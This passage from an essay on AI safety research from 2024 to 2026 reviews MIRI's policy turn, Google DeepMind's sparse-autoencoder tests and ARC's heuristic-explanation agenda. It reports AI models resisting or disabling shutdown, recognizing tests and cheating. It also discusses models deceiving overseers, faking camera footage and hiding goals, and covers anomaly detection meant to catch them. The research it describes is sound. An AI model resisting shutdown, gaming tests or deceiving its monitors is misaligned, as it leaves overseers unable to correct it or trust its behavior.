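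Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. The reader concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and choosing their own agendas than staying at an institute with little hope for their work. The team had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, so the reader was helping to find an organization to host the researchers individually.

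### MIRI's position in 2025 and 2026

The increase in alignment research that Bensinger expected does not seem to have happened. In its December 2025 fundraising post, MIRI described a communications team and a governance team, and said it continued to support "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". It did not say what this research was.

Most of MIRI's published research now concerns how a halt could work. The governance team studies, for example, whether inspectors could monitor the computing power that developers use for frontier AI, and how to verify chip use in a way that owners can't tamper with. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in AI while leaving people access to current, safe applications. In 2026, a workshop on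 technical AI governance accepted six of the team's papers. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), reported this but mentions no technical alignment research, though a newsletter could easily leave out a small project.

MIRI has not revised its 2024 judgment. In the June newsletter, it described its work since the "strategy pivot in 2024" as informing policymakers and the public about the need for a global halt. MIRI states on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", that alignment is not on track, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves the problem. Soares still held this position in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026), he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50% and called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose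 systems while researchers continued with specialized ones, such as AI for cancer research.

MIRI's timelines remained short. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

The premise about public attention has held up well. In autumn 2026, MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing Coxon's resignation, a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, and calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. But attention has not yet produced the halt MIRI wants. Senator Bernie Sanders, who held a forum on the danger in April 2026, said the Senate had not seriously discussed it. Four months earlier, MIRI had written that its conversations with policymakers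 were more productive than before, but that it was unclear how much action they would lead to.

MIRI gave up its 2017 research directions after about three years without the results it wanted. By late 2026, it had pursued its policy strategy for about as long. In January 2024, Bourgon did not name a result or a date that would show the new strategy had failed.

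## 2024 to 2026: Google DeepMind tests sparse autoencoders and changes its goal

While MIRI was turning to policy, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was putting most of its effort into sparse autoencoders, hoping they would lead toward a complete account of how a neural network works. In March 2025 the team reported that the technique had performed worse than a much simpler one on a practical task, and shifted to other work. In December it gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks.

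### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

A neural network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, which would explain why so many neurons respond to several unrelated things. It could do this by representing each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find these directions. Conjecture's team published an early report on the idea in 2022, and interest grew quickly after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023.

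The autoencoder takes in a list of activations, x, from one point in the model. It gives each of its M components a strength, fᵢ(x), and sets most of these strengths to zero. It then rebuilds x as well as it can by adding up the directions, dᵢ, of the components that are still active:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_M(x)d_M

Here b is a fixed starting point. Some of the team's autoencoders had about 131,000 components. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for setting the strengths in order to minimize

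loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active components)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which researchers weight by choosing λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activations in a form no easier to interpret than the original. Training doesn't specify which concepts to find, so researchers look afterwards at the texts that activate a component and work out what it might stand for.

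A low loss does not guarantee that the components match the model's own concepts. Suppose a model has separate directions for "red" and "square", and its training text mentions many red squares. An autoencoder with one component for each concept can rebuild the activations for a red square perfectly, using two components. An autoencoder that merges the two concepts into a single "red square" component can also rebuild those activations perfectly, using only one, so its loss is lower by λ.

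The team spent months reducing its autoencoders' error at a given level of sparsity. Nanda said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. Zero error would have been a clear success but seemed unrealistic, and the team did not know how small the error had to be or what an autoencoder with a given error would be good for.

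Measuring readability directly also had problems. Researchers often ask a language model to describe each component and then predict from the description when the component will be active. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who were members of the team, described an extreme case in which this method misleads. In their example, a small group of unreadable components does all the rebuilding of the activations, while a huge number of others each respond to one particular pair of words. The average component is then easy to describe, even though the components that rebuild the activations are unreadable. Smith and colleagues recommended giving more weight to components that are active more often.

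They also found that the usual penalty limits only how often components are active on average, so a few can be active almost all the time. Changing the penalty largely removed these components but slightly increased reconstruction error. They could not tell whether the new autoencoders were better, because the removed components might have represented something real.

### The test on harmful requests

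The team decided to judge sparse autoencoders by what people could do with them. It reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible on current models. It wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about, that had an objective score, and that gave autoencoders a reasonable chance of beating other methods. It chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot.

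The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one labelled property. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results. A higher total means the request is more likely to be harmful. The competing probes did the same with the strengths of one or a few autoencoder components.

Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar data, but they say they predicted it would do worse on unfamiliar data. A probe that uses every activation can pick up accidental features of its training examples, such as a formatting style common among the harmful ones. They thought a probe restricted to a few readable concepts would have to rely on the ones that really indicate harm.

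They ran the test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with about nine billion parameters. They used 4,046 examples to train the probes, 1,014 to validate them, and 3,850 from other sources to test them on unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, data. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but asked only for something innocent, such as a count of its words. The out-of-distribution examples used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training data.

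The team scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, two harmful and two harmless requests form four harmful-harmless pairs, and a probe that scores the harmful request higher in three of them has an AUROC of 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

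| What the probe used | Familiar requests | Out-of-distribution requests |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations (linear probe) | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| One autoencoder component | Much worse than the linear probe | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder components | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Activations as rebuilt by the original autoencoder | About 0.002 below the linear probe | About 0.048 below the linear probe |

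The results were the opposite of the prediction. Smith and colleagues had suspected that their autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ordinary text instead of conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe, and training new autoencoders entirely on chat data worked about as well. The last row of the table suggests that the gap arose partly because the autoencoder lost some information about harmful intent in its reconstruction error, which hardly mattered until the requests became unfamiliar.

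The team could not fully explain why its prediction failed. It had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence. If that assumption was wrong, even a perfect autoencoder might not have helped. Alternatively, the autoencoder might have missed some of the right concepts or learned them in a distorted form, which better training could fix. It might also have represented accidental features as clearly as meaningful ones, so that using fewer components did not steer the probe toward the meaningful ones. The team had to decide whether to keep improving the technique, but the test could not show whether the technique's faults were fixable.

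The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data. One of the components that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. They corrected this and several other differences in formatting. The corrections also helped the linear probe, so the final scores understate what the autoencoders contributed.

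Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also weighed parallel studies in which autoencoders had done poorly at other kinds of probing, at removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and at steering, which means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations. The few clear successes were mostly in narrow settings. The researchers argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods.

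The team therefore deprioritised research on improving autoencoders. It planned to study models that researchers had trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and how training changes a model. It was open to resuming the autoencoder research if someone made significant progress on the technique's main problems.

### A wider comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They asked whether a researcher who already has five ordinary kinds of classifier gains anything by adding probes built on autoencoders. For each task, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data and then measures it on separate test data, so that an autoencoder doesn't appear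 to win only because someone tried many versions and reported the luckiest one.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoders to help more when ordinary classifiers perform poorly, so they also tried small training sets, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, and deliberately wrong labels. The autoencoders did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

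The researchers also tested the probes on unfamiliar data for eight of the tasks, and the autoencoder probes often did worse than a linear probe there too. One component, whose label suggested that it detected mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. It was mostly detecting the English phrase "living room".

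The study also offers a possible explanation for an earlier result in favor of autoencoders. Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for them when the probe combined information from every token, or piece of text, in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly used only the last token, and with that method autoencoder probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the autoencoder probes use the whole prompt, the figure rose to 19.6%. When they also gave the baseline a good way of using the whole prompt, the figure fell to 8.7%.

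Autoencoders again helped to find flaws in data, but so did simpler methods. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one autoencoder component disagreed with the labels on sentences that were often ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. An ordinary linear classifier also led the researchers to discover the labelling errors, although the single component classified the mislabelled sentences better.

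Kantamneni and colleagues then compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing under ordinary conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. This supports the Google DeepMind team's doubts about its work in early 2024, when it treated a better trade-off between error and sparsity as progress.

The study was not fully independent of the Google DeepMind test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and their colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote the study on removing dangerous knowledge. The steering result came from a different group. The overlap makes the combined evidence somewhat weaker than the same number of independent studies would provide, because the same researchers may have chosen similar kinds of task. It is less likely to have biased the results against autoencoders, because these researchers had put a lot of work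 into the technique.

### Whether classification was a fair test

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thought the probing experiments revealed little about autoencoders, because even an autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's activations into readable concepts might not produce better classifiers. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few concepts. He had never seen a strong reason to expect this, and he thought the negative result counted against interpretability in general more than against autoencoders.

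One reader of the team's post added that the model might have its own concept that overlaps with harmful intent but differs slightly from what people mean by it. An autoencoder that found this concept would describe the model correctly but score worse than a linear probe, which learns directly from human labels. The reader suggested testing whether autoencoders help people predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

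Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of many results and known defects of the technique, and that members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give this result. He would have been happy if autoencoders had come close to the linear probe. A large gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts or because the autoencoders were poor. He argued that either explanation counts against autoencoders if people justify them by their usefulness.

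Nanda and Marks were partly answering different questions. A team deciding where to put its staff needs to know whether a tool is useful, and Nanda's reply is convincing on that question. The test is much weaker evidence about whether networks contain readable concepts that a better method could find.

The task also favored linear probes because thousands of labelled examples were available. Marks thought most of the value of interpretability would come from cases where no data can separate the reasoning people want from the reasoning they don't. One of his examples was ELK's central problem of distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what people would believe. A linear probe cannot learn this distinction because nobody can supply the labels it would need.

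Marks had worked on a method meant for such cases. A classifier guessed people's professions partly from their gender, and researchers used an autoencoder to find and remove the components related to gender, without any data that separated gender from profession. Researchers later found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems, but he still thought almost no other technique could even be tried on them.

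### The change of goal in December 2025

At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team said it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, its own and other people's. Autoencoders still made substantial errors, and larger ones kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may also compensate and hide what the first part did. Newer AI systems were even harder to reverse-engineer because they reason at length, use tools and act over many steps.

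Some of these same systems had also begun to recognize tests, cheat to get high scores or behave deceptively, problems that researchers had discussed mostly in theory. The team thought it could learn more by working on these problems directly than by trying to explain a whole network first. In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, it gave the example of investigating why a model had taken a harmful action.

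Under the new approach, a project starts from a goal that would help make AGI safe, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when people test them. The researchers then choose a proxy task, such as suppressing this behavior in a current model. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail. They keep checking whether success on the task would make them more confident about the larger goal, and replace the task if it would not.

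Exploratory projects can begin without a proxy task, but the team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers then look for an objective test of what they think they have learned. If they cannot find one, they should normally drop the project or extend it once for another fixed period. The team acknowledges that research with slower experiments, such as work on new network designs, needs more time.

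The team favored frequent tests partly because it wanted results within about ten years. It also argued that long projects usually consist of shorter steps, and that researchers make faster progress when they can check each step.

The team's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had misbehaved more once researchers weakened its awareness of being tested. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic used a very simple method. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt suggesting that it was in a test and on one suggesting that it was talking to a real user, and subtracted the second from the first:

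v = activations(test) − activations(real user)

Subtracting v from the model's activations during the safety evaluation made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. The version of v that worked best came from a single pair of prompts. Autoencoders did not work better than it, though Google DeepMind's researchers said that in 2024 they would have expected autoencoders to make this kind of steering easier.

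One possible confounder is that v also contains something related to misbehavior, in which case subtracting v would create some of the bad behavior that the subtraction seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's researchers did not think this had happened but considered it important to check.

The example is better evidence for simple methods than for strict deadlines. Lindsey's group started by wondering what would happen if it steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, rather than by choosing a proxy task. Another project that Lindsey supervised spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal before it found something interesting. He told the Google DeepMind team that he found objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful along the way. The team attributed this to his group's unusually good judgment and its early access to new models, where there was more left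 to discover. It thought most researchers needed stricter limits.

In a second example, from the team's own work, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a program that would have shut it down while it was solving a series of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They did not need to examine its activations. But researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

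### Whether proxy tasks favor short-term work

Several critics thought the new approach would discourage the most important discoveries. One commenter on the December post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be used for, and would have done worse if they had considered only work that might be useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that several of them together could prevent a catastrophe.

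Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, used the history of glassmaking to defend long-term science. Venetian craftsmen had already made fine glass into spectacles, which were very useful, and Galileo's telescope let Venice's rulers see distant ships. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thought AI gives scientists a similar opportunity to learn what thinking is, because they can inspect every calculation in an artificial mind.

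A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped to inform the great scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The revised story is closer to the team's position, because Galileo had a question that his observations could help answer. But he might not have known which observation he needed before he looked, and a two-week limit could end such work too early.

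The team accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much of it there should be. They argued only that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. Whether that is true depends on how many people do each kind of work, which the team admitted was hard to judge. Famous discoveries don't show whether the team was right either, because they leave out the curious researchers who found nothing.

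*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different problem. Researchers judge interpretability methods, which take extra effort, against baselines that do not. The projects that survive are therefore those that beat the baselines, whether or not they help anyone understand a model.

The team had tried to address this concern by suggesting proxy tasks that require understanding. In one of them, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it. But some of those researchers succeeded by searching the training data for suspicious documents, which does not require learning much about how the model works. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the designers rule out shortcuts like this.

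Simple methods may also do better partly because current models do little to resist them. One commenter expected some techniques for getting a model to reveal a secret to stop working on systems smart enough to anticipate them, and wanted researchers to build that awareness into test models now. Nanda's team was willing to use artificial models for narrow questions, but preferred real behavior because artificial models may have quirks that future systems will not share. The two sides worried about different ways a proxy task can mislead, and neither could check its answer against future systems.

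### The case for a separate ambitious bet

Four days after the companion post, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely, the goal that Google DeepMind's team had given up. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger shows many wrong assumptions at once. He also expected AGI to look very different from current models, so people would need to know why a safety method works to tell when it might stop working.

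Gao agreed that research needs feedback, but thought ambitious research already had it. Researchers can replace a component's real activations with ones predicted from its description and check whether the model still performs well. They can make the same check after disabling everything outside the small set of parts, or circuit, that supposedly produces a behavior. Every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests he could think of, so researchers had to use weaker ones for now, but he saw this as room for measurable progress.

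Gao's evidence was a comparison between two circuits. In 2022 researchers had explained a simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Each head contained 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues could now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they had trained new models to have few connections, while the 2022 researchers had explained an existing model. Gao thought the method could be extended to existing models but had not yet shown this.

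One commenter doubted that complete understanding is possible, because an AI system contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Fully answering even one question, the commenter argued, would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter wondered how ambitious work would differ from pragmatic work if its researchers settled for good but incomplete explanations, but still wanted some people to pursue the ambitious work because its results might apply to very different future systems.

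Another commenter gave a stronger reason for keeping the two bets separate. If developers use a partial signal of bad behavior to improve a model, they may teach it to hide the signal. A deeper explanation might let them correct the cause of the behavior. Partial methods could therefore do well on today's proxy tasks but never become very useful.

These arguments support having some ambitious research in the field, but they do not show that Google DeepMind's team should do it. The team had called reverse-engineering one bet among several, and the field loses less when one team stops this work if other groups continue it. Gao was pursuing it at OpenAI, though he was speaking for himself and not his team, and ARC was still seeking full explanations of network behavior by more mathematical means. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from later in December, argues that each camp has noticed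 something important and missed something else.

### Autoencoders after the decision

Work on autoencoders continued after the change of goal became public. Three weeks later, on 22 December 2025, a post announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma models. This is consistent with the team's decision, since the team still valued autoencoders for discovery. For example, in one project the team supervised, autoencoders had revealed components that were active when a model recognized a person or thing it knew facts about. Strengthening or weakening these components could make the model invent answers or say it did not know.

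The evidence that autoencoders find a model's real concepts weakened in 2026. An Oxford research program, described in *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), started from the view that not all of an autoencoder's components correspond to features that people can interpret and act on. Its researchers suggested either rethinking the basic units of analysis or letting people question and edit models in ordinary language.

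*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested the problem more directly, using artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for around 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild much of its input while missing nearly all the features that produced it.

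The researchers then tested autoencoders on activations from real models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had either the components' directions or their patterns of activity fixed at random values. If training had found meaningful concepts, the random versions should have done much worse.

| Measure | Version with random parts | Fully trained autoencoder |
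|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few components | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behavior | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small differences could mean that training teaches autoencoders very little about a model's concepts, or that the measures are too crude to detect what they learn. The results on artificial data favor the first explanation, but real networks may be organized differently. Either way, the result supports Google DeepMind's decision to stop treating lower reconstruction error as progress. It also exposes a weakness in the team's new approach of testing autoencoders on practical tasks, such as probing and changing a model's behavior. An autoencoder that does well on such tasks may not have found real concepts unless it also clearly beats a random version.

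Some results still favor the technique. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledged a study in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information in text, although they did worse when the data were only in English. The negative result on steering, one of the parallel studies behind the March decision, is also in dispute. According to the title of a reply mentioned in *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford, autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. If that is right, the team would lose one of its stated reasons for the decision, but the results on harmful requests and on the 113 datasets would be unaffected.

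## 2023 to 2026: ARC keeps its bet and makes it easier to test

Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete explanations of neural networks in 2025, but ARC kept pursuing them. Its plan, adopted in late 2022, was to solve ELK by finding heuristic explanations of a network's behavior. Over the next few years, a method based on ARC's theory was outperformed in an early experiment, and a former researcher published a detailed case against the plan. ARC then put its vaguest goals aside and concentrated on a mathematical claim it could test on small networks.

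### How a heuristic explanation works

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe statements they cannot prove. According to the twin prime conjecture, for example, infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Around one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n being prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime for about one n in 190. This chance falls as n grows, but so slowly that the expected number of pairs is infinite.

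The argument presumes that two facts are independent, which can be wrong. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one. This is false because one of any two neighboring numbers is even, and pointing that out immediately changes the estimate. In a 2022 paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, ARC's researchers looked for a general procedure for this kind of reasoning. It would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, return a best guess, and revise the guess when someone adds an argument.

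A trained network is also a mathematical object, so ARC hoped to explain its behavior in the same way. The quantity might be how often the network answers correctly, and the arguments would describe the structure that training built into it. The plan depends on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation that, in a suitable language, is not much longer than the fact itself. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who, according to ARC, asked why mathematicians sometimes think an unproved statement is likely to be true.

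ARC wanted a computer to search for the explanation while the network was training. The explanation might be as large as the network, and nobody expected people to be able to read it, so ARC needed programs that could use it.

### Two uses for an explanation

The first use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags inputs where a model's output has a different internal cause than it did in training. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi described how it would work for the AI system that guards a diamond. Developers collect many examples in which the cameras show the diamond and nobody could have tampered with them. They find an explanation of why the cameras show it, which always depends on the diamond being in the vault. Later, a program compares the model's activations with this explanation. If the system steals the diamond and fakes the footage,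 the cameras show the diamond for a new reason and the program raises an alarm, without anyone having to label examples of undetectable tampering.

ARC often studied a simpler case, because a "different reason" is hard to define in general. In this case, people trust a slow model but not a fast one that does the same tasks. An anomaly is any input on which the two models would give different answers. The detector has to find anomalies in about the time the fast model takes, without running the slow one.

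The second use is estimating the probability of rare outputs. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If a model fails on one test input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss the failure, which may still become common once conditions change. Developers might be able to use an explanation of how the model works to estimate the probability of failure before anyone sees one, and then train the model to reduce that probability.

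### The rare-output experiments

ARC published its first experimental paper in October 2024 and summarized it in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024). The researchers compared ways of estimating how often a small language model, with one to four layers, would rank a particular token first as the next piece of text. They chose tokens that the model would very rarely rank first.

One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects for the search by giving them less weight. If the search makes such inputs 1,000 times as common as normal, each one counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other, activation extrapolation, came from ARC's own ideas. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the activations, and calculates how much of that distribution would lead the model to output the rare token. One version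 splits each set of activations into two parts and treats them as independent, so the parts from a thousand runs can be recombined into a million sets.

Both methods did better than plain random sampling, but importance sampling, the baseline, did better than activation extrapolation, ARC's own method. Importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, so it would not work on a model that failed only when given a signal no tester could guess. ARC's approach is meant to avoid this weakness, but the experiments did not include such a model, so the advantage remained theoretical.

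### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory for more than a year and left because he had become very skeptical of it. ARC supported him in writing about the obstacles he saw and recommended his three posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plans. He gave the full plan about a 0% chance of success, while his impression was that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. He still thought the work might produce a useful technique by accident, the way he believed interpretability research had produced sparse autoencoders.

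Matolcsi's greatest worry was that some of what a network does can't be explained by anything inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training text, and the reason they did lies in American history, not in the model. He called this an empirical regularity and thought ARC's method would have to accept it as a brute fact. But a method that accepts brute facts too easily is useless, because it could also accept that a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, and a deceptive model would show the same regularity in the test data.

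Explanations that refer to goals create a similar problem. Someone who expects to find food in a store usually reasons that the staff are competent and that their job is to stock the shelves. There may be no other short explanation in a world full of people and AI systems. But applying this reasoning to the vault establishes only that a competent system is trying to make the cameras show a diamond, which is true whether it guards the diamond honestly or fakes the footage.

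Matolcsi also doubted that a computer could find the explanations with a practical amount of computation. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having connected the two facts. A search that favors deeper explanations might use up its available computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reached anything relevant to safety. ARC needed a rule for directing the search to the right questions, and he saw no plan for one.

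He also did not see how ARC would create a formal language for heuristic arguments, which mathematicians have never had. He compared the organization to builders who start a bridge across the Atlantic from both ends. The builders laying bricks in Liverpool were the researchers studying tiny networks, and those laying the road in New York were the researchers planning how to use explanations that nobody yet knew how to write.

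He found even the no-coincidence principle dubious. The Hadamard conjecture, for example, says that certain square grids of 1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. The principle therefore more or less committed ARC to the view that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. The principle is hard to refute, because in this case, as in any other, someone may still find the explanation.

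### Why an alarm might not separate good causes from bad

Matolcsi's third objection was that mechanistic anomaly detection might fail even if ARC could find good explanations. In one of his examples, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI system builds its own swarm and shoots them down. Nothing like this happened in training, so a detector that flags every new cause would treat the successful defense as an anomaly, just as it would faked footage. Other researchers at ARC agreed that such false alarms would occur, but expected them only in stranger situations than Matolcsi did. He thought an unfamiliar model of drill might be enough to cause one.

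A looser definition of the usual cause has the opposite fault. An AI system might behave well in training only because this helps it gain power later. If it then turned on its owners, its reason would still be to gain power, so a detector might find nothing unusual.

ARC proposed a way to tell tampering apart from honest but unfamiliar behavior. Half-finished tampering tends to leave contradictions. If a system has faked the footage of one camera but not of another, one shows the diamond and the other doesn't. If an honest system does only half of its work, the robber may get the diamond, but the footage is still consistent. A program could therefore delete parts of a plan and check whether the predicted footage became inconsistent.

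Matolcsi thought the idea was clever but saw several ways it could fail. If the robber is also attacking the cameras, an honest system that does half its work will protect some cameras and lose others, so its plan will look like tampering. A dishonest system might hire people to do all the tampering, and then deleting part of the plan would not produce a contradiction. He also couldn't see what the proposal had to do with heuristic explanations, since researchers can disturb a model's inputs or activations without them.

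He was no more optimistic about the simpler case with two models. A fast chess program and a slow one that searches every possible continuation may often choose the same move. He could not imagine how anyone would match the fast program's activations to steps in the exhaustive search, and so detect when the fast program was about to lose on purpose.

### Two replies from ARC

Hilton replied to Matolcsi in a comment, speaking for himself. He thought the best case for the research did not depend on the full plan. In his view, if ARC developed a framework for heuristic arguments and could convincingly apply it to neural networks, it would very probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network would be. He saw anomaly detection and rare-output estimation as ways to test and refine the plan, and was willing to revise both. He agreed that explaining everything a network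 does was "incredibly daunting and ambitious", and wanted ARC to find concrete points of disagreement and test them.

Matolcsi replied that even this smaller goal would require ARC to deal with empirical regularities. After discussing the point with others, Hilton agreed, at least for any realistic use in alignment, because developers train realistic models on data from the world. He still thought ARC should mostly solve the formal problem first, since the problem of empirical regularities would then become more concrete.

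Another commenter argued that ordinary training already solves the problem of where to direct the search. Gradient descent has no explicit rule for which facts to memorize and which to derive from others, yet models learn to do both. If ARC could design a loss for explanations that worked in parallel with the model's training, the search might inherit the same choices. Matolcsi was not convinced, because ordinary training only has to produce good predictions, while ARC's search has to expose scheming even when that doesn't improve any predictions.

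In 2026 someone who had just returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, answered Matolcsi's first post again. ARC had changed its position on two of the main objections. It no longer accepted that facts about pure computation could go unexplained. In 2025 it had thought it might have to treat the value of a queen in chess as an unexplained regularity, which raised the question of why it shouldn't treat a model's honesty the same way. It now aimed to explain everything that follows from the rules of a well-defined task. For example, it wanted to be able to calculate how much less often a program wins at chess after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing many games. Only facts about data from the outside world could remain unexplained, and ARC would look for the simplest set of such facts from which it could derive the model's behavior.

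ARC also thought it no longer needed a rule for dividing effort among questions. It now imagined a family of estimates, Gₘ(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the amount of computation. A network with a trillion parameters would have a single explanation of roughly that size, built up during training and meant to help with almost any question about the network. π would leave out unimportant details, which the estimator would work out, if necessary, by using a larger m.

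These replies make the plan more definite and more demanding, as the commenter acknowledged. ARC still has to separate what a model has learned about the world from how it computes, and it has postponed most of that work. Matolcsi told the commenter that he no longer followed the research closely enough to respond.

### The matching sampling principle

The more definite plan is built around the matching sampling principle, which ARC adopted in about 2025. ARC conjectures that analyzing a network's structure can estimate anything that running it on random inputs can, at least as well. In the version ARC mostly works on, for any network design and desired precision, some structural method should do at least as well as sampling on average across networks of that design with random weights.

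ARC calls such a method mechanistic. ARC's Michael Winer admitted in a June 2026 post for the organization that the word has no clear definition, but he gave a rule that captures most of its meaning. A mechanistic method never relies on the assumption that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. For example, it does not allow researchers to infer that a model's average error is low because the error was low on 100 random inputs. Deceptive models are dangerous because that inference fails for them.

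Winer illustrated the difference with a question about whole numbers. Each number gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 6 = 2 × 3 gets +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets −1. The task is to estimate the average of these values for all the numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, after checking only m of them.

Sampling adds up the m checked values and divides by m, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic method starts from a general argument that about half of all numbers should get +1, so its first estimate of the average is zero. It also presumes that the values are independent, so it keeps its estimate of zero for the unchecked numbers and divides the sum of the checked values by 2³⁰, the total count of numbers. Suppose m is 1,000, and 520 of the checked numbers get +1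 and 480 get −1.

| | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the checked values | 40 | 40 |
| Divided by | 1,000 | 1,073,741,824 |
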